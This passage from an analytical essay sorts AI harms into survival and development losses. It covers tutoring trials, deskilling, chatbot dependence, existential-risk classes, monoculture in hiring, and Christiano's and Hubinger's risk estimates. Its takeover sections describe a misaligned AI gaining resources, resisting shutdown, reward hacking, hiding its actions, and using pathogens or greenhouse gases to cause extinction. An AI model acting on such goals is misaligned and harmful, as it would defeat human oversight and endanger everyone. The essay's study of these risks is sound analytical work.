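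An analyst can put the risk under survival before such a test is done, because the cell identifies the kind of harm at stake. The evidence so far leaves the probability of that harm very uncertain.

### What trials of AI tutors found about learning

Researchers can study learning more directly than suicide, because they can randomly choose which classes get an AI tutor and then test everyone. They usually report the difference in scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60% of the others.

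That was the gain in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial there with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons. Teachers prepared the lessons, pupils worked with the chatbot in pairs, and the class then discussed the results. An outside organization wrote and ran the tests. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Stronger pupils gained more. The trial's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one standard deviation below it.

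The gain was smaller in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools over two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The trial cannot isolate the effect of the AI, because many pupils in the comparison group also used practice software, and Khan Academy appears to produce similar gains without an AI tutor.

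Almost all the Tennessee pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Sen's approach helps explain why access is a poor measure of development. A tutor is a resource, and people differ in how far they can turn a resource into a capability. Pupils who cannot say what they do not understand may get little from a tutor that responds only when asked.

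*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

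Using the assistant is unlikely to have caused a loss this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If that 15% accounted for the whole average loss of 0.37 SD, they would have lost about 2.5 SD each on average, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. Access might have affected the other students indirectly, for instance by changing how their instructors taught, or instructors might have differed in how strictly they graded. The assistant also wasn't usually acting as a tutor, since only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students rather than answer them directly.

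The most encouraging evidence comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). In this trial of 7,200 students, researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD. Students' course ratings did not rise detectably, a reminder that satisfaction is a poor guide to learning. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked best, and it mainly covered applied science and mathematics.

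These trials do not support a single conclusion about AI and learning because they tested different tools, used in different ways. The Maryland trial also measured grades, which may reflect participation as well as knowledge. An earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Oreopoulos and Low describe, compared two ways of using GPT-4. High school students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that guided students without giving them the answers avoided this harm. A student who leaves all the work to a chatbot is therefore at real risk of a development loss, but one who uses it to practise may gain.

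### Losing skill and handing over judgment

Adults can also lose abilities they already have. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, benign growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had begun routinely using software that highlights possible growths, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. If the software caused the drop, it led doctors to find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every thousand patients they examined without it.

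The researchers did not assign the software at random, so the drop may have other causes, such as a change in the season or the mix of patients. Comparing two three-month periods also cannot show whether the skill would return with practice. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way, and the AAMC, an association of American medical schools, finds little evidence so far of widespread loss. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy for it.

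A person may also hand over a judgment that they can still make themselves. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The doctors who saw the flawed advice did significantly worse, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial shows that bad advice can mislead trained people while they are using a chatbot, but not that they would reason worse without it later.

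The distinction matters because one problem may be easier to reverse than the other. If a doctor merely trusts a system too much, a warning or a rule that she must record her own diagnosis first might solve the problem at once, but if she can no longer recognize an adenoma, she needs retraining. Testing her without the AI can show which problem she has, but only if she was also tested before she began using it.

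### When a development loss threatens life

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is itself a development risk. OpenAI looks for possible signs that users are exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Such attachment is close to a loss of what Nussbaum calls affiliation. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened attachment, or 1.2 million people if there are 800 million users. Some of them also show signs of suicidal planning, but OpenAI does not say how many, so we cannot add the two figures to get the total number of people affected.

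Dependence may also lead to self-harm. According to Top Class Actions (2026), Florida alleges that ChatGPT's design encourages emotional dependence by having it act as a friend or confidant. A teenager who confides only in a chatbot might stop seeing friends, so that nobody notices when he becomes suicidal. The loss of his friendships belongs under development from the day they begin to fade, and the danger to his life belongs under survival. If someone intervenes in time to save him, the development loss will still have happened. Depression may also come first, making a person withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. An analyst who then blamed the dependence for the suicide risk would be mistaking a symptom for a cause.

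Losing a job can shorten life too. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Among the men, death rates in the year after the layoff were 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect then shrank but did not disappear, and they estimated that a man who lost his job at forty could lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. The layoffs were not caused by AI, and the result may not hold where unemployed people have better health care and support.

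If AI replaced such a worker, the loss of work, income and choices would count under development immediately, and the higher chance of an early death would count under survival as an estimate. Nobody could prove that the layoff caused one worker's heart attack, but comparing a thousand similar workers, some laid off and some not, could show how much the average risk had risen.

### Recording both without counting twice

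When one chain of events affects both survival and development, an analyst can avoid counting the same harm twice by following four rules:

1. Give each loss its own entry, with the name or description of the person who bears it and the dates when it begins and ends.
2. Record a death, or the chance of one, under survival. This entry includes everything the person would have had afterwards.
3. Record under development only what the person loses while alive, and end the entry at death.
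4. Link the entries for the same person, and count that person once in any total of people harmed.

Suppose that 1,000 people become dependent on a chatbot and lose touch with their friends for a year. Two then die by suicide, and the other 998 need another year to rebuild their friendships. The analyst records two deaths under survival and, under development, 1,000 years of isolation for the first year and 998 for the second. The number of people harmed is 1,000, not 1,002, because the two who died were also among those isolated. Recording a second year of isolation for them would count the same loss twice, since the harm of their deaths already includes the loss of those friendships.

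The same rules work for a forecast, in which each of the 1,000 people faces a 0.2% risk of death and a 99.8% chance of a second year of isolation. An analyst who combines the entries into one score has to decide how many years of isolation are as bad as a death, and the record should show that choice.

| Case | Under development | Under survival | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence followed by suicide | Friendships lost until death | The death | One |
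| A layoff that shortens a worker's life | Work, income and choices lost while alive | The years of life lost | One |
| A doctor loses skill and misses a growth that becomes a fatal cancer | The doctor's lost skill | The patient's death | Two |

In the last case, both entries count in full because two different people suffer. The doctor has lost a skill that may matter to her livelihood and her sense of what she can do, and she would have lost it even if every patient had been healthy. But if the analyst rates her loss as severe only because patients may die, the analyst is counting those deaths twice, since they are already in the survival column. Her entry should cover only what the skill was worth to her.

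## Telling survival from development risks for humanity

For humanity, only extinction counts as a loss of survival, so a disaster could kill billions of people without counting as one. If a plague left a million people alive, the deaths would be individual-level losses, and the survivors' loss of a working civilization would be a species-level loss of development.

### Bostrom's and Ord's classes

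Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential catastrophes relies on the idea of technological maturity, the point at which humanity has nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. He distinguishes four classes:

| Class | What happens | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | Survival |
| Permanent stagnation | People survive but never reach maturity | Development |
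| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is bad and beyond repair | Development |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for ever | Either |

Permanent stagnation includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and a plateau where people stop advancing. In a flawed realisation, people might have the technology to end poverty and disease but live under a system that prevents them from using it that way. People are still alive in both classes, so both are development risks. The exception is one of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation, in which unconscious machines replace humans, because this falls under extinction in the four-cell grid.

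Subsequent ruination is defined by when the loss happens, so it can be either a survival risk or a development risk. A mature civilization might destroy itself in a war, which would be a loss of survival, or hand power to a tyrant whom nobody could ever remove, which would be a loss of development.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what they leave behind. He describes three kinds: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but cannot rebuild civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form that people cannot escape. Like Bostrom, he counts only permanent losses. Separating collapse from dystopia is useful because they call for different precautions. Stores of seeds and technical manuals might help survivors rebuild after a collapse, but they would do little for people living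 under a worldwide dictatorship.

### The argument from misaligned superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than humans at almost everything, and it is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want. The argument that such a system could cause human extinction has five premises:

1. Developers will build a superintelligence.
2. It will pursue goals that its developers did not intend and cannot correct.
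3. For most such goals, it will achieve more if it gains resources and stops people from switching it off.
4. People will be unable to stop it.
5. Once in control, it will kill everyone or make the Earth uninhabitable for them.

The first four premises lead to a takeover. Only with the fifth do they lead to extinction.

Recent progress has made it more plausible that developers will build a superintelligence soon. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that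 OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object that academic arguments about existential risk leave out most of what progress in AI depends on. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment or political conditions that advanced AI would need. Most assumed that capabilities would keep rising. One exception was a paper by Thorstad, who argues that scarce resources and the laws of physics will eventually limit any path to better AI.

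These gaps are real, but filling them would not necessarily remove the risk. A shortage of chips could delay superintelligence without preventing it, and a physical limit helps only if it lies below the level at which people lose control. Bareis and colleagues also collected their papers in September 2024, long before the results that Christiano cites. Their criticism of papers that assume, without evidence, that AI will become conscious is stronger. The argument above does not need that assumption, since a chess program can beat its opponent without being conscious.

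Another objection is that, even if AI keeps improving quickly, its effects on society may depend more on how fast people and organizations change how they work. AI may also be much better at tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, than at open-ended ones. In that case, a run of mathematical results is weak evidence that AI could soon outwit governments, and societies have some time to strengthen their defences.

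Christiano argues, as Patel summarizes him, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Such a system could pose this risk even if hospitals and ministries had not adopted it. The risk therefore depends largely on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones such as strategy and persuasion, which researchers can study before any takeover happens.

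The premise about unintended goals rests on a known weakness of training. Developers reward a system for high scores, and it may learn to get them without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing that the company does not yet have a plan to solve the problem.

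The premise about resources does not require malice. In Bostrom's story, a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked the question as a side effect of collecting matter. The premise is weaker for a system with a modest goal, such as finishing one report by Friday and then stopping. But a promise to build only systems with modest goals would be hard to keep, because companies want agents that can pursue large goals for a long time without help.

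In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano compared people trying to stop such a system to one person trying to stop the US military. People would have a much better chance before the system was built, but Christiano doubts that they would take it, partly because companies guard their models and methods poorly. If one company paused for safety reasons, a rival or a foreign government could steal its work and carry on. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks fixing this security problem would take at least months and possibly a year.

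### RAND's analysis of extinction

Even an AI system that nobody could stop would need some way to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organization RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could do this, leaving aside whether it would try. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tested it against three known dangers that AI might use: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

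They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. An AI system that launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads could not target everyone directly, irradiate all the usable farmland or raise as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. However, the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because the AI system would have to find a way to infect or kill them too.

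Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team found that an AI system would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. They judged extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible, and thought that someone might create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger.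 He recommends investing in AI safety research, reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and monitoring more closely for pandemics.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that killing everyone would be much easier for an AI system that had already taken control. It could order some people to kill others, or have a few of them build weapons under a false pretext, and it could take as long as it needed. This is a good answer to the objection that isolated communities might survive, because a community that could hide from a plague for a year could not hide from a hostile power forever. But the argument assumes that the takeover would last, and it does not show that the system would have a reason to kill the people it controlled.

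Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Extinction as a side effect would have to happen another way, for example if a system took over the world's land and energy for its own projects and left people unable to feed themselves. The study covers only three known weapons, so it reveals little about how likely that is.

### What Hubinger and Christiano estimated

In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was over 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low and attributes the later danger to inadequate safeguards.

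Christiano's estimates, made two months later, are about takeover. He told Patel the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. In Toronto he said a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments would slow development down.

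| Estimate by | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | Over 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development is as fast as possible | Three years from November 2026 | About 50% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | A century from 2020 | 10% |

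Three of these numbers are about 10%, but each is for a different event over a different period. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", as humans do today, and that nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but adds that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people lived. His estimate therefore includes outcomes in both cells of the species row.

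Turning a takeover estimate into an extinction estimate requires judging how likely a takeover is to lead to extinction. If the chance of a takeover is 10% and one takeover in five would lead to extinction, takeover contributes 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If four in five would, it contributes 8. People could also use AI to cause extinction without a takeover, for instance by designing a set of pathogens, and that risk would have to be added.

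We also cannot convert the estimates into one another. A steady 10% risk every year would add up to about 65% over ten years, but Christiano does not claim that the risk is steady. Dividing his 10% chance of takeover by his one-in-three chance of superintelligence would not show how often superintelligence leads to takeover, because the one-in-three figure is conditional on developers not slowing down, while the 10% includes scenarios in which they take precautions.

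Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports another remark by Christiano, that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of the people in his audience. This claim is about individual survival and could be true even if humanity survived. It means that an AI accident is more likely to kill them than any other single cause, such as heart disease, but the probability could still be below 50%.

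Public debate often ignores such differences. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes people arguing over "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and quoting odds of 10%, 20% or much more for an AI "catastrophe" alongside Hubinger's odds of extinction. People who give the same p(doom) may therefore disagree about whether anyone would survive.

Bareis and colleagues distrust such numbers altogether, because they make a guess look objective and the person offering it look like an expert. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so the figures are individual judgements. Still, a number has some advantages over a phrase. Someone told only that the risk is "high" might imagine 2% or 60%, and cannot tell later whether the speaker has changed their mind.

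It is also unclear which way people inside AI companies are biased. Bareis and colleagues argue that companies exaggerate the power of AI to raise their own value. Coxon, by contrast, wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down in public the fears they express in private. Each claim could be true of different people, which is another reason not to treat one person's estimate as the view of a profession.

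### How people could lose control gradually

Humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these systems have always needed people to keep them running. That need would disappear if AI did the work instead.

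In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make things for people. A manager who disliked this could keep human staff, but would lose business to competitors that switched to AI.

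Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines could replace those officers. Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, but if AI systems could spread it, it would no longer depend on healthy human followers.

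Each system may not correct the others. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. This would protect people's economic power but weaken their political power. Companies that profited from automation could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth.

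Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Both are losses of development, but absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction if people could no longer get food or shelter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional because it accumulates from smaller disruptions with no single agent behind it.

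Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story every feedback makes the loss worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. History gives reason to expect more resistance. Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect holdouts to lose to competitors and AI-assisted police to stop protests early. The outcome would depend largely on timing, because a general strike is a serious threat while the economy runs on human labour but not after machines have taken over the work. If organizations are slow to hand work over to AI, people will have longer to use this leverage. Slow change alone would not protect them, though, because the incentives to automate would remain. Jedlička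 expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict, and does not promise a safe outcome either.

### What would make a loss permanent

As a route to existential catastrophe, "lock-in" means that nobody can change course at all. Power is locked in if one group or system can never be removed. Values are locked in if the same aims keep guiding society whoever holds office, for instance because each generation of AI systems trains the next to follow the same principles. The term is often used in a weaker sense, for an early choice that has become expensive to change, as when a country has built all its railways to one gauge.

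People could lock in bad values that they believe are good. If Europeans in 1700 had been able to make their moral views permanent, they might have locked in an acceptance of slavery. Ord's unrecoverable dystopias include worlds that their inhabitants want because they are mistaken about what is good, worlds that a small group imposes, and worlds that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to change. Gradual disempowerment could produce the third kind, since each company and government might be doing what competition required.

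Past tyrannies suggest what permanence would take. They have ended in several ways, and AI could interfere with each:

| How tyrannies have ended | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| The ruler died and a successor changed course | A system could carry out the ruler's instructions indefinitely |
| Soldiers or police refused orders | Machines could replace them |
| People rebelled or went on strike | Surveillance could find the organizers, and the economy might not need the strikers |
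| A foreign rival defeated the regime or offered a better example | A worldwide regime would have no foreign rivals |

A loss becomes harder to reverse as more of these exits close. A national dictatorship with robot police would still face rivals abroad, and a worldwide government would still face the risk of mutiny if its police were human. Even if every exit in the table were closed, calling the loss permanent would be a forecast, because machines break down, instructions turn out to be ambiguous, and nobody has observed an AI-run state for even a decade. Christiano says it would be "hard" for humanity to recover after a takeover, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be impossible. An analyst should therefore list the remaining ways to recover and estimate how likely each is to work, instead of writing "permanent".

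### Whose idea of potential?

People who call these outcomes a loss of humanity's potential have to explain what the potential is for. Suppose everyone agreed to stop at today's technology and their descendants lived contentedly for a million years. They would never reach technological maturity, so their history would count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's scheme, as would a collapse into lasting misery. Someone who values a simple life or a healthy planet more than mastery over nature might call the contented history a success.

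In a related criticism, Bareis and colleagues argue that Bostrom's appeal to potential ties AI risk to longtermism, which they describe as valuing possible future people above those now alive. Many longtermists would reject that description, because they hold that future people matter as much as we do and that there may be very many of them. But the worry about tying AI risk to a particular moral view does not depend on that description. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on methods for studying existential risk, argues that the field's most influential framework relies on a moral outlook that is not representative of humanity.

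Bostrom's reply, which he made in 2013, is that people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable and should therefore preserve their ability to find out and to steer accordingly. On this view, potential is the ability to choose among many futures, with no single future as the goal. Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe the loss as people no longer being able to direct resources towards the ends they choose.

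Sen's distinction between fasting and starving applies here too. A humanity that could develop further but prefers not to still has the capability to do so. The contented million years would then involve no loss of development as long as each generation could change its mind. If the first generation destroyed the means of changing course, its descendants would have lost that capability, even if they never noticed. The grid's development column is therefore better understood in terms of choice than technological maturity.

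The reply still relies on some value judgements. A community that believes it already knows the right way to live may see no loss in settling the matter for ever. Humanity also has no single will, and some groups may dread the new kinds of minds that others want the freedom to build. But the reply now rests on a modest assumption, that later generations should be able to decide for themselves. The survival cell does not need even this assumption, since people can agree that extinction would be terrible while disagreeing about what the future is for.

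### Sorting a risk to humanity

Once an analyst has found that a harm is at the species level, three questions place it on the grid:

1. Do people remain? If not, the harm belongs under survival.
2. If they do, can they recover what they have lost? The harm belongs under development either way, but a drastic loss is existential only if they cannot.
3. Who could still change course? The answer may be the public, a small group, only AI systems, or nobody.

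Asking who could still change course helps check whether humanity could recover from a loss. A loss that ordinary voters could reverse is not permanent, however bad it looks, but if only a few rulers could reverse it, recovery depends on their goodwill. Knowing who could change course also helps establish whom to persuade and how urgently.

| Outcome | Do people remain? | Can they recover? | Who could change course? | Cell |
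|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens kill everyone | No | No | Nobody | Survival |
| A plague leaves 800,000 people, who rebuild | Yes | Yes | The survivors | Development, not existential |
| AI systems take over but let people live | Yes | Doubtful | The AI systems | Development, existential if permanent |
| AI gradually replaces people in work and government | Yes | Yes at first, then less and less | Voters and governments, while these still need people | Development, existential if it becomes permanent |
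| A worldwide regime rules through machines | Yes | Only if the rulers allow it or the machines fail | The rulers | Development, existential if permanent |
| All countries halt AI but could resume | Yes | Yes | The public | Development at most, not existential |

Some outcomes move from one cell to the other, and the rules for recording one person's losses also apply to them. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a takeover at 10% and thinks one takeover in five would lead to extinction. The record should show 2% under survival and 8% under development, for takeovers that humanity survives. If a takeover ends in extinction, the years from the takeover until the last person dies also count as a loss of development.

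## Tracing how harm to individuals becomes harm to humanity

A takeover by AI systems would harm humanity directly. Most of the AI harms on record, however, have struck particular users, patients or job applicants. Four links can connect harms like these to a loss for a society or for all of humanity:

| Link | How it works | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Many people suffer separate harms | Twice as many users means about twice as much harm |
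| Shared failure | Many people depend on one system, or on systems that make the same mistakes | The same people lose again and again, or many lose at once, more often than chance would explain |
| Feedback | Harms weaken the institutions that would have corrected them | Recovery from similar shocks takes longer each time |
| Divergence | Each person gains from a choice that leaves the whole worse off | Individual results improve while a measure of the whole gets worse |

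### Addition

Suppose talking to a voice assistant causes one driver in 100,000 to crash each year. If 100 million drivers use the assistant, it will cause about 1,000 crashes a year, and if 200 million use it, about 2,000. One driver's crash does not make a crash in another city more likely. Investigators could confirm that the harms are simply adding up by checking that the crash rate per driver stays steady as use grows, and that the crashes are scattered rather than bunched on particular days.

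Addition alone never moves a harm to the species level, because a list of the victims still describes the whole harm. It can, however, make another link possible. When one doctor can no longer find growths in the bowel without software, the hospital can ask a colleague. But if almost every doctor separately loses the skill, nobody can teach it to the next generation or notice when the software goes wrong. The harm then depends on how many skilled doctors remain, which can't be worked out just by counting those who have lost the skill.

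### Shared failure

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Hiring is the usual example. Suppose that 10,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and that each employer's screening model rejects 41.8% of them. The models might be independent of one another, or all ten employers might use the same one:

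| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Applications rejected | 41,800 | 41,800 |
| People who pass all ten screenings | About 45 | 5,820 |
| People who fail all ten screenings | About 2 | 4,180 |

An applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten employers is about 0.016% (0.418^10) if their models are independent, but 41.8% if they share one model, because anyone who fails once then fails every time. Each employer rejects 4,180 people in both cases, so no employer could discover the difference from its own records.

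The 41.8% is a real average from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. The software scores applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed every screening, which is far below the 41.8% in the shared-model case but more than chance would produce. Most of these applicants were scored by different models, but those models used the same game results, because applicants could replay the games only once every 330 days.

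The 4% represents only about 21 of 522 applicants. Independent employers might also have rejected some of them, since some people are weak candidates for many jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of quality. For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection was about as common there as chance would predict. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons independent employers might agree. A fairer test would put the same real applicants through both pymetrics and a set of unrelated screening methods.

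The software also did not shut anyone out completely. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. For these applicants, though, the shared vendor meant a longer search for work. In a simulation of people applying more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

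Employers that buy models from different companies may still reject the same applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models from ten developers before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model chose between pairs of invented applicants. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Some of this agreement is desirable, because post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs, and the weaker applicant should lose. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten. An older applicant who suspects one employer's model of bias may therefore face the same bias at other employers.

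A monoculture can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. Under certain conditions, the algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

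This happens because the firm that chooses second suffers from the shared ranking's mistakes. If the algorithm wrongly ranks an excellent candidate near the bottom, both firms miss her. A separate evaluator might notice her. The algorithm's greater accuracy can make up for this, but if it is only slightly more accurate than the humans, losing a second opinion may matter more.

The loss is small in the examples that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate. In one with two firms, the expected quality of the people hired is about 4% lower with the algorithm, and in one with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also describe conditions in which sharing a ranking does no harm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when any number of firms each do what is best for themselves, the people hired are together worth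 at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes that each source of advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order, which may fail if the advice is biased against a group. It also concerns only the quality of those hired, so firms could hire excellent people every year while all rejecting the same others each time.

In finance, algorithms that behave alike can hurt people who never used them. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, explains that funds using similar algorithms and data may all sell at once and cause a crash, even if nobody misuses the technology and no algorithm malfunctions. A Spanish farmer who owns no shares may then lose income. Each fund's contribution is too small and too hard to trace for anyone to hold that fund responsible, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

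Simultaneous losses do not prove that a shared system caused them. Svetlova quotes Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who blamed synchronized losses among AI models for the market fall of March 2020. But the spread of the coronavirus gave investors of every kind the same reason to sell that month. To confirm the link, investigators would have to show that firms using the same model lost money together more often than similar firms that faced the same news but used different models.

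A failure of this kind would reach the species level only if people everywhere depended on the system and had nothing to replace it with. One AI model running the power grids and hospitals of every country might meet that condition, but a single hiring system used by employers across one country falls well short of it.

### Feedback and accumulative risk

An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms rather than from one decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that research has concentrated on decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, and has neglected accumulative ones. The two differ at each step:

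| Step | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage |
| Spread | The superintelligence reaches almost every system that society depends on | Each harm spreads through particular parts of society |
| Growth | The more resources the superintelligence gains, the harder it is to stop | The harms worsen one another and make recovery harder |
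| Catastrophe | The superintelligence kills everyone or takes permanent control | A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse |

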